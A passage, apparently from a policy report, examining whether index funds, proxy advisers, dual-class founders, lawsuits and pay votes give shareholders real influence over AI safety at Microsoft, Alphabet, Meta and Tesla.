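Their wider records suggest that they opposed most or all of these requests. In the year to June 2024, Vanguard supported none of about 400 environmental and social proposals at American companies, and BlackRock supported about 4% of those it voted on worldwide. Both gave similar reasons: many proposals were too prescriptive, had little bearing on the company's value, or asked for something the company already did. The last reason is easy to give at Microsoft because it publishes an annual report on responsible AI.

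If all three did vote every share against the human rights proposals, they decided the outcome. Had they switched their 1.61 billion votes, the proposal on data operations would have received about 59% and the one on customers' abuses 58%. The AI data proposal would still have failed, with 45%. A majority vote would have been only advisory, but few boards would ignore a request that their three largest index fund shareholders supported.

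### How a stewardship team works

A few dozen people at each fund manager decide how to cast these votes. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), the American law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst counted 45 stewardship staff at BlackRock, 21 at Vanguard and 12 at State Street. Each manager held shares in more than 11,000 companies around the world. The teams have grown since. BlackRock's reached about 70 people, who voted at more than 15,000 meetings a year, or over 200 each. Most of these meetings fall within a few months in spring.

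Teams cope with this by deciding in advance how to vote on the questions most companies face, such as how many boards a director may sit on or when executive pay is too high. Each manager publishes these policies. An analyst checks the ballot against them, often using data from a proxy adviser, and most votes need no further thought. Senior staff handle contested elections and prominent proposals. American rules require funds to publish their votes once a year, by the end of August, so savers may have to wait more than eight months to learn how their fund voted at a December meeting.

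Teams also meet companies privately. Vanguard Capital Management's *Quarterly Engagement Report Q1 2026* (2026) states that the purpose of these meetings is to inform its voting decisions. Its sister business, Vanguard Portfolio Management (2026), met 118 companies between 12 January and 31 March 2026, a small share of the thousands it invests in. The business leaves strategy to directors and managers, and does not use the meetings to pursue public policy aims, which it considers the job of elected officials. Microsoft's lead independent director and the chair of its pay committee regularly talk with large institutional investors about governance and pay.

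These meetings are a poor way to find out whether an AI system is dangerous. Federal disclosure rules stop a company from giving selected shareholders important information that it has withheld from the market, unless they agree to keep it confidential. An index fund manager would rarely want such information, because it could restrict the firm's trading. So the team can ask which committee oversees AI and how often it meets, but it will not normally see unpublished test results. The team can learn whether the board has a process, but it would need technical staff to judge whether that process is any good, and the economics of index funds make such staff hard to justify.

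### What a manager earns from monitoring

Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers spend too little on stewardship because savers receive nearly all the benefit. If a manager looks after $10 trillion, charges 0.05% a year, and raises the value of its holdings by 0.1% through better monitoring, the holdings gain $10 billion but the manager's fees rise by only $5 million a year.

- Gain to savers: 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion
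- Extra fees for the manager: 0.05% × $10 billion = $5 million a year

If the monitoring cost $6 million a year, the manager would lose money on it, even though savers would gain far more than it cost. The extra fees of $5 million a year continue for as long as the savers stay. Even if they continued forever, they would be worth $100 million today at a 5% discount rate, which is only 1% of what savers gain. Many index funds charge less than 0.05%, which makes the manager's share even smaller.

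The same calculation works for a single company. BlackRock's Microsoft shares were worth about $299 billion in the 2026 figures. If its stewardship team found a way to make Microsoft 1% more valuable, BlackRock's clients would gain about $3 billion, and at a fee of 0.05% BlackRock would earn another $1.5 million a year. It would gain no advantage over Vanguard or State Street, because their funds hold the same shares and would rise just as much without paying for the work.

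Bebchuk and Hirst argue that index fund managers also have reasons to avoid offending companies. They sell retirement plans to companies whose directors they vote on, and a manager that used its power openly would risk politicians restricting that power. Bebchuk and Hirst examined almost 4,000 shareholder proposals from a ten-year period and found none from BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street.

Several scholars think this account is too pessimistic. Jonathan and Katharina Lewellen, in *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance* (2022), estimated that the average institutional investor earned an extra $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1%, which would pay for much of an analyst's time. However, the estimate includes fees from the new money that better returns attract, and an index fund cannot outperform a rival tracking the same index.

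Jill Fisch, Assaf Hamdani and Steven Davidoff Solomon reply in *The New Titans of Wall Street* (2019) that index funds compete with funds that pick shares as well as with each other. If badly run companies drag down the index, savers may move their money to managers who can avoid those companies. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock add in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that a holder with 8% of the votes has more reason to vote carefully than almost anyone else, because its vote is far more likely to decide the result. A large manager can also work out its view on an issue such as staggered boards once and apply it to thousands of companies.

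There is evidence that this kind of pressure works. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim, in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), compared companies just on either side of the line between two share indexes, where the amount of index fund money differs for reasons unrelated to how well a company is run. Companies with more index fund money had more independent directors, fewer takeover defences and more equal voting rights.

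All of these are standard features that an analyst can check from a public filing. The research therefore gives some reason to expect that index funds could get AI companies to adopt a board committee on safety or an annual report on testing, if the fund managers asked for them. It gives little reason to expect the managers to notice that a particular model was unsafe, because that requires expensive work on one company, and Bebchuk and Hirst's arithmetic suggests they have little incentive to do it. At ExxonMobil in 2021, a hedge fund did this work and the index funds only had to judge the result.

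### The objection that they have too much power

Other critics worry about what would happen if index fund managers used their votes vigorously. John Coates, a Harvard law professor, argues in *The Problem of Twelve* that the growth of index funds will give about a dozen people practical power over most large American companies. Savers did not choose these people for their views on how companies should behave, and most could not name them. Coates sees no easy remedy, because the same growth has given ordinary people cheap and diversified investments. Bebchuk and Hirst, who share part of this concern, estimated in *The Specter of the Giant Three* (2019) that the three managers' share of the vote at large American companies would rise from about a quarter to about 40% within two decades.

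Dorothy Lund's *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (2018) goes further, proposing that the law should restrict voting by index funds and leave decisions to investors who choose their shares. Lund argues that an index fund manager with no reason to study a company will either follow a general policy that may not suit the company or copy someone else's recommendation. In both cases, the manager's votes dilute those of investors who have studied the business.

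At Microsoft, this would remove up to 1.6 billion votes and give more weight to managers like Capital Research, who can sell their shares if they dislike the company's direction. These managers may know more than index funds about Microsoft's prospects. But because they can sell, they have less reason to care about harm that appears years later, and they too would have to build any expertise in AI safety from nothing.

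Coates's point is stronger for AI because the same people vote at competing developers. At the end of 2025, the funds for which Vanguard's larger stewardship team now votes held 552 million Microsoft shares, 719 million Amazon shares and 162 million Meta shares, according to Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information* (2026). A company that delays a model for further testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it would make some sense for the team to ask all of them for the same precautions, which few other private bodies are in a position to do.

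Antitrust law makes it risky for a fund manager to ask several AI companies to slow down. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their holdings in competing coal producers to reduce output and raise prices. The managers denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. If a manager's stewardship team suggested making such a request to AI companies, its lawyers would surely think of this case.

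### The retreat since 2025

In February 2025 the SEC's staff made it harder for large fund managers to press companies by changing its guidance on a filing rule. Anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company must report it, and investors who don't intend to influence control of the company may use a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must use Schedule 13D, which requires them to disclose their plans and recent trades and to report important changes within two business days. Schedule 13D would be close to unworkable for a manager that trades every day and owns more than 5% of thousands of companies.

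Under the guidance, a manager can explain its views in a meeting, and how they inform its votes, and still use the short form. It may lose the right to use that form if it presses for a specific change and makes its support for directors depend on the company's response, even by implication. The guidance's examples of such changes include ending a staggered board, changing executive pay and adopting a particular environmental or social policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while their lawyers studied the new guidance.

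Under this guidance, a manager could tell Microsoft that it expects directors to oversee the risks of AI, and could vote against directors whose oversight it found weak. The danger would come from linking the two, by warning the board that it will vote against the lead independent director unless Microsoft adopts a particular safety test. Without such a warning, a company has less chance to change course before the vote, and may have to guess afterwards why some investors opposed a director. State Street holds less than 5% of Microsoft, so the rule does not apply to that holding, but a stewardship team is unlikely to speak differently to each company.

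Fund managers have also divided their voting power. BlackRock now has one stewardship team for its index funds and another for funds that pick shares. Vanguard announced its own split in June 2025 and completed it on 12 January 2026, creating two advisory businesses with independent stewardship teams. More than a thousand revised ownership reports followed in March (Mueller, Ising and colleagues, 2026, *New Considerations for Reporting Beneficial Ownership by The Vanguard Group*).

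Based on figures for the end of 2025, the split divided Vanguard's 9.7% holding in Microsoft into one of 7.4% and another of 2.2%. This addresses part of the complaint about concentrated power, because a company or a challenger must now persuade two Vanguard teams, and the smaller team's holding is well below the 5% line. The teams may often agree anyway, as they did over ExxonMobil's move to Texas.

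Fund managers have also begun to give savers some say in how their shares are voted. BlackRock began offering large clients a choice of voting policies in 2022, and Vanguard and State Street have offered a similar choice to millions of individuals in some of their funds. A saver typically picks from a short list, which may include following the board's recommendations, following the manager's own policy or giving more weight to environmental and social concerns. The fund then votes that saver's portion of its shares accordingly. If the saver doesn't choose, the manager decides how to vote.

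Voting choice partly answers Coates's objection, because it returns decisions to the people whose money is invested. It does little for anyone worried about a particular AI system, because the menus offer only general approaches. A saver cannot use them to support a safety proposal at Microsoft and oppose a climate proposal at the same meeting. If many savers chose different policies, the managers' votes would also partly cancel out, and boards would have less reason to fear them.

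Proxy advisers have come under more direct attack. Texas passed a law in 2025 requiring them to warn clients when their advice is not based solely on financial interests, but a federal judge blocked its enforcement against ISS and Glass Lewis. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and asked the competition authorities to investigate them. Glass Lewis had already announced that it would stop issuing standard voting recommendations in 2027 and instead apply each client's own policy. In January 2026 the asset management arm of JPMorgan, the largest American bank, replaced its proxy advisers in the United States with an internal AI system that analyses the ballots.

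Proxy advisers have made errors, and two firms had great influence over how other people's shares were voted. But a challenger with a good case could once win over many small institutions by persuading ISS. If each institution applies its own policy or software, the challenger has to make that case many times, which makes a contest more expensive.

The right to make proposals is also in doubt. Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027, even as SEC reduces oversight* (2026) reports Microsoft's response to the SEC's plan to withdraw from the process and leave it to the states. Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, which filed the AI data proposal in 2024, asked the company to keep the existing conditions. These let someone who has held $2,000 of shares for three years file a proposal. Microsoft agreed in writing to keep them for one more year. After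 that, unless the company renews the promise or the SEC drops its plan, the smallest shareholders may have no guaranteed way to put a question about AI on the ballot.

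## Alphabet and Meta: votes that founders can defeat

Alphabet owns Google and its Gemini models, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram and wants to develop "personal superintelligence". At each company, the founders own shares with ten votes each, which give them more votes than all other shareholders combined. Outside shareholders therefore could not replace either board even if they all voted the same way, whereas Microsoft's could replace its board if enough of them agreed.

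### Who holds the votes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its unlisted Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. According to Alphabet (2026), Larry Page has 27.4% of the votes and Sergey Brin 25.3%, almost entirely through Class B shares. Neither has a majority alone, so their control depends on them voting together. If they disagreed, either could win a vote with the support of about 60% of the Class A shares.

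Alphabet's non-voting Class C shares protect the founders' voting power. The company pays its staff in these shares, which dilutes shareholders' economic stakes but not their votes, as *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis from a financial data company, points out. According to Alphabet's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), Brin also owned about 360 million Class C shares in February. These bring his total stake to 5.9% of the company. If Page holds the two classes in the same proportion as Brin, the founders together own about 12%.

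Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controls 99.8% of the company's ten-vote shares, according to its *Proxy Statement* (2026). All the other directors count as independent under the stock exchange's rules, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to elect or remove any of them without anyone else's agreement.

| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Shares with one vote (millions) | 5,824 | 2,196 |
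| Shares with ten votes (millions) | 836 | 342 |
| Shares with no vote (millions) | 5,456 | None |
| Founders' part of all shares | About 12% | 13.5% |
| Founders' part of the vote | 52.7% | 60.8% |

Index funds matter much less here than at Microsoft. BlackRock has 2.5% of the votes at Alphabet and 2.8% at Meta.

### Estimating what outside shareholders want

Neither company publishes its results by share class, so the views of outside shareholders have to be worked out from the totals. At Meta's meeting on 27 May 2026, NorthStar, an investment firm, proposed through its pension plan that the board move to one vote per share, within seven years or another period that the board could justify. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the count:

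- For: 1,312.7 million votes
- Against: 3,647.7 million
- Abstaining: 8.3 million

The proposal therefore won 26.4%. Zuckerberg had 341.8 million shares with ten votes each and 0.6 million with one, or 3,418.9 million votes. He cannot have cast them in favour, because the whole total in favour was much smaller than that. Taking them away from the votes against leaves the outside shareholders:

- Outside votes against: 3,647.7 − 3,418.9 = 228.8 million
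- All outside votes: 1,312.7 + 228.8 + 8.3 = 1,549.8 million
- Outside support: 1,312.7 ÷ 1,549.8 = 84.7%

The calculation is less certain at Alphabet, where people other than Page and Brin own about a tenth of the Class B shares. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B share voted with the board, which gives 96% outside support for equal voting. This is the highest possible figure, although the paper calls the method conservative, because if some Class B holders didn't vote or voted for the proposal, more Class A holders must have opposed it. Removing only Page and Brin's votes gives about 79%. Either way, a large majority of the other shareholders wanted equal votes.

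The table applies the Meta calculation to the other Meta proposals and uses the published estimates for Alphabet.

| Request in 2026 | Company | Total support | Outside support (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | Alphabet | 31.1% | 96% |
| One vote per share | Meta | 26.4% | 85% |
| Voting results by share class | Meta | 20.1% | 64% |
| Report on the data used in AI | Alphabet | 12.2% | 38% |
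| Report on the data used in AI | Meta | 10.1% | 33% |
| Outside assessment of AI misinformation | Alphabet | 9.3% | 29% |
| Privacy assessment of AI chatbots | Meta | 6.6% | 21% |
| Formal duty for a board committee to oversee AI | Alphabet | 3.7% | 11% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | Meta | 3.4% | 11% |
| Report on water used for AI | Alphabet | 1.5% | 5% |

Proposals for equal voting have had similar support for years. At Alphabet, the 2025 proposal won 3.83 billion votes, or 30.6% of the total, according to a filing reproduced by Equibles. The investors behind the proposals estimated that year's support among outside shareholders at 98% at Alphabet and 88% at Meta. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* gives their estimate for Meta in 2024 as 84%.

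The founders' votes defeated the proposal for equal voting, but every AI proposal in the table would have failed even under equal voting. The two requests about data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that had filed a similar one at Microsoft. In the proposal on misinformation, the Canadian investment manager Vancity asked Alphabet to hire an outside assessor to find further ways of limiting false output. In the proposal on board oversight, the pension plan of the United Church of Canada asked Alphabet to add responsibility for AI, including its effects on human rights, to its audit committee's charter. As at Microsoft, none of the proposals covered how the company tests its most capable models or who can stop a release.

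Support was higher in 2024, when Arjuna Capital asked both companies to report on misinformation from generative AI. Those requests won less than a fifth of the total vote but roughly half of the outside vote. Outside support for a request that Meta report on antisemitism and other hate on its platforms fell sharply from 2025 to 2026. The request's supporters put the 2025 figure at more than 46% of independent votes in a filing published by ICCR (2026), a coalition of mainly religious investors. By the method above, the 2026 figure was 21%.

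The big fund managers explain much of the difference in support between proposals for equal voting and proposals on AI. If the 96% estimate is right, only about 145 million Class A votes opposed equal voting at Alphabet. BlackRock alone could cast more than twice that many, so it cannot have voted all its shares against. A stewardship team can support equal voting as a general policy, but for a proposal on AI it has to judge whether one company's existing controls are adequate. NBIM, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, declined to support a proposal on Alphabet's climate goals and the energy that AI uses. It said it does not back such requests where a company appears to have no significant gaps in its management or reporting.

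### The founders' case for control

Before Google listed its shares in 2004, Page and Brin told prospective shareholders in a letter that they wanted a structure "designed for stability over long time horizons". They said new investors would share fully in Google's economic future but have little influence over its strategy. They compared this structure to that of newspaper companies, including The New York Times, where the owning families used special shares to protect the company from outside pressure.

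Alphabet's board still argues that the structure lets managers make large, risky investments without worrying about short-term returns, and it now gives the company's AI work as an example. Alphabet's capital spending rose by 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion. Meta's shareholders have been less patient with this kind of spending. In October 2025 a fall in its share price, which supporters of equal voting blame on alarm over its AI spending, cut the company's value by $214 billion. At an ordinary company, a fall like that might have encouraged a hedge fund to nominate rival directors, as Engine No. 1 did at ExxonMobil, but at Meta such nominees would have no hope of winning against Zuckerberg.

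The same protection would cover a founder who wanted to be careful. If Page and Brin held back a model for six months of further testing and Google lost customers as a result, no shareholder could remove them for it. They would be equally safe if they released the model early and ignored investors who asked them to wait. Founder control makes the public more dependent on the judgement of one or two people, without favouring either decision.

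Investors have become more willing to accept such structures. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data on new American listings from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida. According to his data, 41% of companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class.

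Since 1980, newly listed technology companies with multi-class shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is fairly good evidence that founder control does not ruin young companies, but weaker evidence that it makes them succeed, because founders with the most promising businesses are best able to insist on keeping control. Share returns also don't measure harm to people who own no shares.

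Critics of multi-class shares can point to *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, which found that companies with such shares start out with higher valuations than similar companies, on average, but lose that advantage as they age. Open MIC, a group that organises shareholder campaigns at technology companies, argues in its brief *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) that the record of social media shows what founders do when investors cannot check them, and that AI is too important to leave to "founder kings".

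Critics of founder control can point to many problems at Meta, including more than $2 billion of regulatory fines in 2022. But Alphabet's shareholders have little to complain about financially, since its annual profit rose 32%, to $132 billion, 21 years after it listed. The case against founder control there has to rest mainly on accountability.

### Time limits on extra votes

The compromise usually proposed is a sunset clause, which converts the founders' shares into ordinary ones after a fixed period. The Council of Institutional Investors, an American association of pension funds and other large investors, recommends seven years. A seven-year sunset would have ended founder control at Google in 2011 and at Facebook in 2019.

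Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue for time limits on founders' control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A founder's vision may be worth protecting when a company lists, but the founder may be less suited to running it 20 years later, when the business and the technology have changed. Founders can also sell most of their shares while keeping their votes, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel would let the other shareholders vote to extend the founder's control. Robert Jackson, then a member of the SEC, reported in 2018 that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent control traded at a significant discount to those with a sunset clause. But few companies had such clauses, and those that did may have been better run in other ways.

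Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon object in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019) that any fixed period is arbitrary, because nobody can know at the time of listing whether a founder will be doing harm or good in year seven. A founder about to lose control may also act badly, for example by selling the company or taking risks to raise the share price. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon prefer clauses tied to events, such as the founder's death, departure from management or sale of most of the shares. A clause of this kind might already have ended the extra votes at Alphabet, where Page and Brin no longer run the company, but it would have changed nothing at Meta.

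Seven years is also a long time to wait when a company is building dangerous technology. A developer that listed in 2026 with such a clause would remain under its founder's control until 2033.

A time limit on the founders' control of Alphabet or Meta would require amending the company's charter, and the founders can defeat the shareholder vote that an amendment needs. Open MIC therefore urged investors to press AI companies before they listed, when the companies still needed outside money and had not settled their terms, but SpaceX and Anthropic have since given their founders control.

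### The narrowing route for shareholder proposals

Shareholder proposals have also become harder to get onto the ballot at these companies since 2025, when the SEC changed how it supervises Rule 14a-8, the federal rule that gives small shareholders access to the ballot. In February 2025 its staff withdrew guidance that had helped keep proposals on broad social questions on the ballot, and went back to asking whether an issue was significant for the particular company. In November 2025 the staff announced that, for the season running to September 2026, they would stop ruling on most company requests to leave proposals out. A company still had to give notice and state its reasons, but a shareholder who disputed them had to go to court.

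Alphabet and Meta nevertheless put ten shareholder proposals each on their 2026 ballots. The SEC's plan to abolish the rule would go much further.

Even the existing rule on repeat proposals works badly where founders hold most of the votes. A company may leave out a proposal if one on the same subject in recent years won too little support. The threshold is 5% of the vote if shareholders had considered the subject once, 15% if twice, and 25% if three times or more. The founders' votes count towards the total, so if all the Class B shares at Alphabet oppose a proposal, it needs about 47% of the outside vote to reach 15% overall.

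Alphabet's shareholders have voted on the request for a report on AI data at least twice, and its 12% support in 2026 was below that threshold. Alphabet could therefore keep the subject off the ballot for three years, although more than a third of outside votes were in favour. At Meta, the equal-voting proposal won 26.5% of the votes cast for or against it, just enough to prevent the company from excluding it. If outside support had been 80% instead of 85%, Meta could have excluded it too.

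Shareholders can still raise proposals from the floor of a meeting, as one did at Alphabet in 2025, or pay to send their own materials to other voters. They can also vote against directors. At Meta in May 2026, holders withheld 859 million votes from John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor. If Zuckerberg supported Elkann, as he presumably did, about 55% of the outside votes went against Elkann, who still won with 83% of the total. The board can see such results, but they don't threaten its members' seats.

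### Lawsuits over privacy and competition

Shareholders can still sue when a founder has enough votes to defeat their resolutions. In 2018 shareholders brought a derivative suit over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The plaintiffs included CalSTRS, the Californian teachers' pension fund that later backed Engine No. 1. In 2019 the company paid a $5 billion federal fine for breaking an earlier privacy agreement. The plaintiffs wanted Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers to repay $8 billion in fines and costs, as KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case* reports.

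They claimed that the directors had breached their Caremark duty to oversee the company. They also alleged that the board had agreed to the $5 billion fine partly to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). The defendants denied all the claims. *$190M Settlement Secured in Case Against Meta*, a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Scott+Scott, describes the case as the first Caremark claim to reach trial.

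The trial began in July 2025 and ended on its second day, when the parties settled before Zuckerberg had to testify. They disclosed the terms in November, and the court approved them by April 2026. The directors' insurers, rather than the directors themselves, paid Meta $190 million. Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* puts the lawyers' fees and expenses at about $58 million. That left Meta with about $132 million, or five cents a share, eight years after the scandal became public.

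According to Insurance Journal (2025), the settlement required closer monitoring of privacy, more protection for employees who report privacy failures, and a code of conduct for directors that deals with conflicts of interest. PPC Land reports that Meta had 90 business days to introduce its governance measures once the settlement took effect. The settlement did not change who controlled the board. Zuckerberg remained chairman and chief executive, and Marc Andreessen, another defendant, won re-election in May 2026 with roughly 87% of the outside vote.

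A similar suit did more to change Alphabet's board. Shareholders had accused its leaders, including Page and Brin, of letting Google break competition law. In the settlement, Alphabet agreed to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The money comes from the company rather than the accused leaders. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that a federal court will continue to oversee the reforms.

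Alphabet set up the committee in October 2025. Its remit includes risks from AI "as needed", and it met once before the end of the year. The lawsuit explains the committee's creation much better than the church pension plan's proposal on AI oversight does, because the committee was one of the settlement's terms months earlier. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests instead that the proposal had moved the company to create it. According to the pension plan, Alphabet also removed explicit oversight of civil and human rights from its committees' charters the same month it set up the committee.

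Shareholders may find such suits harder to bring in future. *SpaceX Took Official Step To Go Public* (Renta, 2026) notes that Texas lets companies set a minimum stake for shareholders who sue, as high as 3% of the shares. Meta has considered leaving Delaware but has not done so. At its market value of about $1.5 trillion, a 3% minimum would be a stake of about $45 billion.

### The states' settlement over children's safety

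The largest penalty came from governments. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hidden the dangers. A federal trial involving four of the states began in Oakland, California, in August 2026. Meta settled in the trial's second week for up to $18 billion, payable over ten years. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* reports that the deal covers 48 states, but not Florida, whose attorney general thought it too lenient, or New Mexico, which had already won its own verdict.

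Meta has agreed to pay up to $18 billion, of which about $12.7 billion is certain, according to *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B* (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026). Meta will withhold the other $5.3 billion unless its competitors, including Alphabet's YouTube, make similar payments and adopt stricter limits for young users.

Meta's shareholders bear the cost of the settlement in proportion to what they own. If the full $18 billion falls due, Zuckerberg, who owns 13.5% of the company, will bear about $2.4 billion. The other shareholders will bear $15.6 billion, although they could not have outvoted him on any of the decisions that led to the settlement. Investors did not seem worried, and Meta's shares rose by about 1% that day. Schwartz's *Meta to pay $18B, make teen safety changes in states deal* cites a Reuters estimate that the total equals about one month of Meta's revenue.

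Under the settlement, Meta agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day, lock them out between midnight and 6 a.m., hide "likes", block beauty filters and improve its age checks. The reported terms do not change its board or share structure.

Some investors had seen the danger before the trial. In May, ICCR (2026) published their case for a report on whether Meta could tie executives' pay to child safety. The investors, who together held over $800 million of Meta's shares, cited the New Mexico jury's $375 million penalty in March and more than 2,000 pending cases. Three months before the settlement, about 89% of the outside votes did not support them.

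## Tesla, 2025: shareholders vote to give the chief executive more control

Tesla makes electric cars, but its priorities are now self-driving software and a humanoid robot called Optimus. In November 2025 its shareholders approved an award that could roughly double the voting power of its chief executive, Elon Musk. Each Tesla share carries one vote and Musk had far less than half the votes, so the other shareholders could have rejected the award, unlike their counterparts at Alphabet and Meta.

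### Musk's demand for a quarter of the votes

Musk owned more than a fifth of Tesla before he sold shares in 2021 and 2022, partly to buy Twitter. In January 2024, when he owned about 13%, he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, which would be "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Otherwise, he wrote, he would prefer to build such products outside Tesla. He had already founded the AI developer xAI in 2023. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that governance experts thought the threat might conflict with his duties as Tesla's chief executive.

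In July 2025 Musk told investors that he didn't want activist shareholders to be able to oust him easily, according to Fortune (2025). He accepted that the board should still be able to fire him if he went "crazy". In October he added that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it. This was a kind of safety argument, in which the danger was that someone else might control powerful machines.

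A quarter of the votes gives a shareholder a lot of influence over a board election. If holders of 75% of Tesla's shares vote, a challenger needs votes from more than 37.5% of all shares to win.

- If Musk has 13%, the challenger needs 37.5 of the other 62 points, or about 60%.
- If Musk has 25%, the challenger needs 37.5 of the other 50 points, or 75%.

Tesla's board is also staggered, so a challenger would have to win at two annual meetings to replace most of it.

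### What the award could deliver

The award consists of 423.7 million shares in 12 equal tranches, each originally about 1% of the company. To earn a tranche, Musk must bring Tesla to a given market value and also meet one of a list of operating targets. Jacobs (2025), in *Tesla shareholders approve $1 trillion pay package for Elon Musk*, describes them:

- **Market value:** $2 trillion for the first tranche, rising in steps to $8.5 trillion for the last. Tesla was worth $1.54 trillion at the time.
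- **Adjusted annual profit:** from $50 billion to $400 billion. Tesla had made $4.2 billion in the third quarter of 2025.
- **Products:** 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to its self-driving software, a million robots deployed and a million robotaxis in commercial service.

At a market value of $8.5 trillion, the shares would be worth about $1 trillion. Musk's filing on the grant shows a deduction of $334.09 a share, or about $142 billion in total.

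Until Musk earns a tranche of the award, Tesla's company secretary votes those shares under a fixed agreement. Once he earns it, he can vote the shares but can't sell them until 2033 or 2035. In an interview that Tesla (2025) filed with the SEC, the company's chair, Robyn Denholm, said it was "a little bit weird" that people were discussing the money, because the award was about voting influence.

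None of the targets measures safety. *Tesla's Shareholders Want Elon to Get Paid* (Ervine, 2025) mentions a concern that the award encouraged outsized risks in developing autonomous vehicles. Musk would lose heavily if a disaster ruined Tesla's share price before his shares vested, so he has some reason to be careful. But a million robots count towards the target whether or not Tesla has tested them well.

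The board presented the vote as a decision about whether to keep Musk. In a late October letter, Denholm warned shareholders that Tesla could lose him if they voted no. Investors feared that his departure would sink the share price, according to Castanet's *Musk could become history's first trillionaire*. The proxy adviser ISS objected that nothing in the award guaranteed that Musk, who was also running SpaceX and xAI, would give Tesla his attention (Carlson and Hull, 2025, *Tesla shareholders should reject Musk's $1 trillion pay package, ISS advises*).

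### How the large holders voted

Shareholders approved the award on 6 November 2025 with 76.7% of the vote. The board held the vote because Nasdaq, where Tesla is listed, requires shareholders to approve pay in shares, according to the proxy statement in PRI's *Tesla Proposal for Approval of the 2025 CEO Performance Award*. Texas law, which had governed Tesla since its move from Delaware in 2024, did not require a vote.

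Profit, a Pakistani business magazine, reported that the move to Texas also allowed Musk to vote his own stake of roughly 15%. Ervine cites an estimate that support was 66.9% without insiders' holdings. Excluding only Musk's stake gives about 71%. On either figure, a clear majority of the other votes were in favour.

Norway's fund manager, NBIM, voted against the award because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and Tesla's dependence on one person. The Californian pension fund CalPERS also opposed it. So did New York City's pension funds and several state treasurers, according to Manifest's *Tesla Trillion* (2025). New York State's comptroller called it "pay for unchecked power", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk Offers Lofty Promises After $1 Trillion Tesla Payday* reported. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis (2025) thought the award would dilute shareholders too much.

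Florida's pension board supported it. So did Schwab Asset Management (2025), which said that the award aligned the interests of management and shareholders.

Of the three largest index fund managers, Vanguard did not answer reporters' questions before the vote, and BlackRock and State Street declined to comment, according to *Musk Wins 1 Trillion Pay Package* (2025). BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) explains that the company never announces its votes before a meeting, to avoid influencing other investors. The Irish Times' *Vanguard's John Bogle would have been aghast at Elon Musk's pay deal* (2024) noted that Vanguard and BlackRock had both supported Musk's previous award in a June 2024 vote, although Vanguard had opposed it in 2018.

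The 2025 totals do not show how each manager voted, but the three almost certainly did not all vote their full holdings against the award. Shareholders cast about 2.45 billion votes, of which some 570 million did not support it. The three managers together held about 17% of Tesla, or roughly 570 million shares, so their holdings alone would have accounted for about all of those votes, and NBIM and many pension funds were also among the opponents.

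The three managers could not have stopped the award, though they had decided the contest at ExxonMobil. Even if all three had supported it and then switched every share to a vote against, about 1.31 billion votes, or 53%, would have remained in favour. That majority would have depended on Musk's own votes.

Individuals own an unusually large part of Tesla. From September the company aimed advertisements at them on Facebook, Instagram, X and Google, and ran one on the streaming service Paramount+. Many people who disliked Musk's politics or worried about falling car sales had probably sold their shares by then. Randall Peterson of London Business School thought the remaining shareholders were mostly believers.

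Shareholders sometimes reject very large pay awards. In May 2026, shareholders of Welltower, an American owner of housing for older people, cast 81% of their votes against an $821 million package for its chief executive. BlackRock and State Street opposed the package and Vanguard supported it, according to *The Accountability Gap* (2026), an analysis published by the investor coalition ICCR. Vanguard voted on 25 of the American pay packages that shareholders rejected in 2026, and supported 17 of them. But the Welltower vote was only advisory, so investors could object to the award but not block it.

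### The vote on investing in xAI

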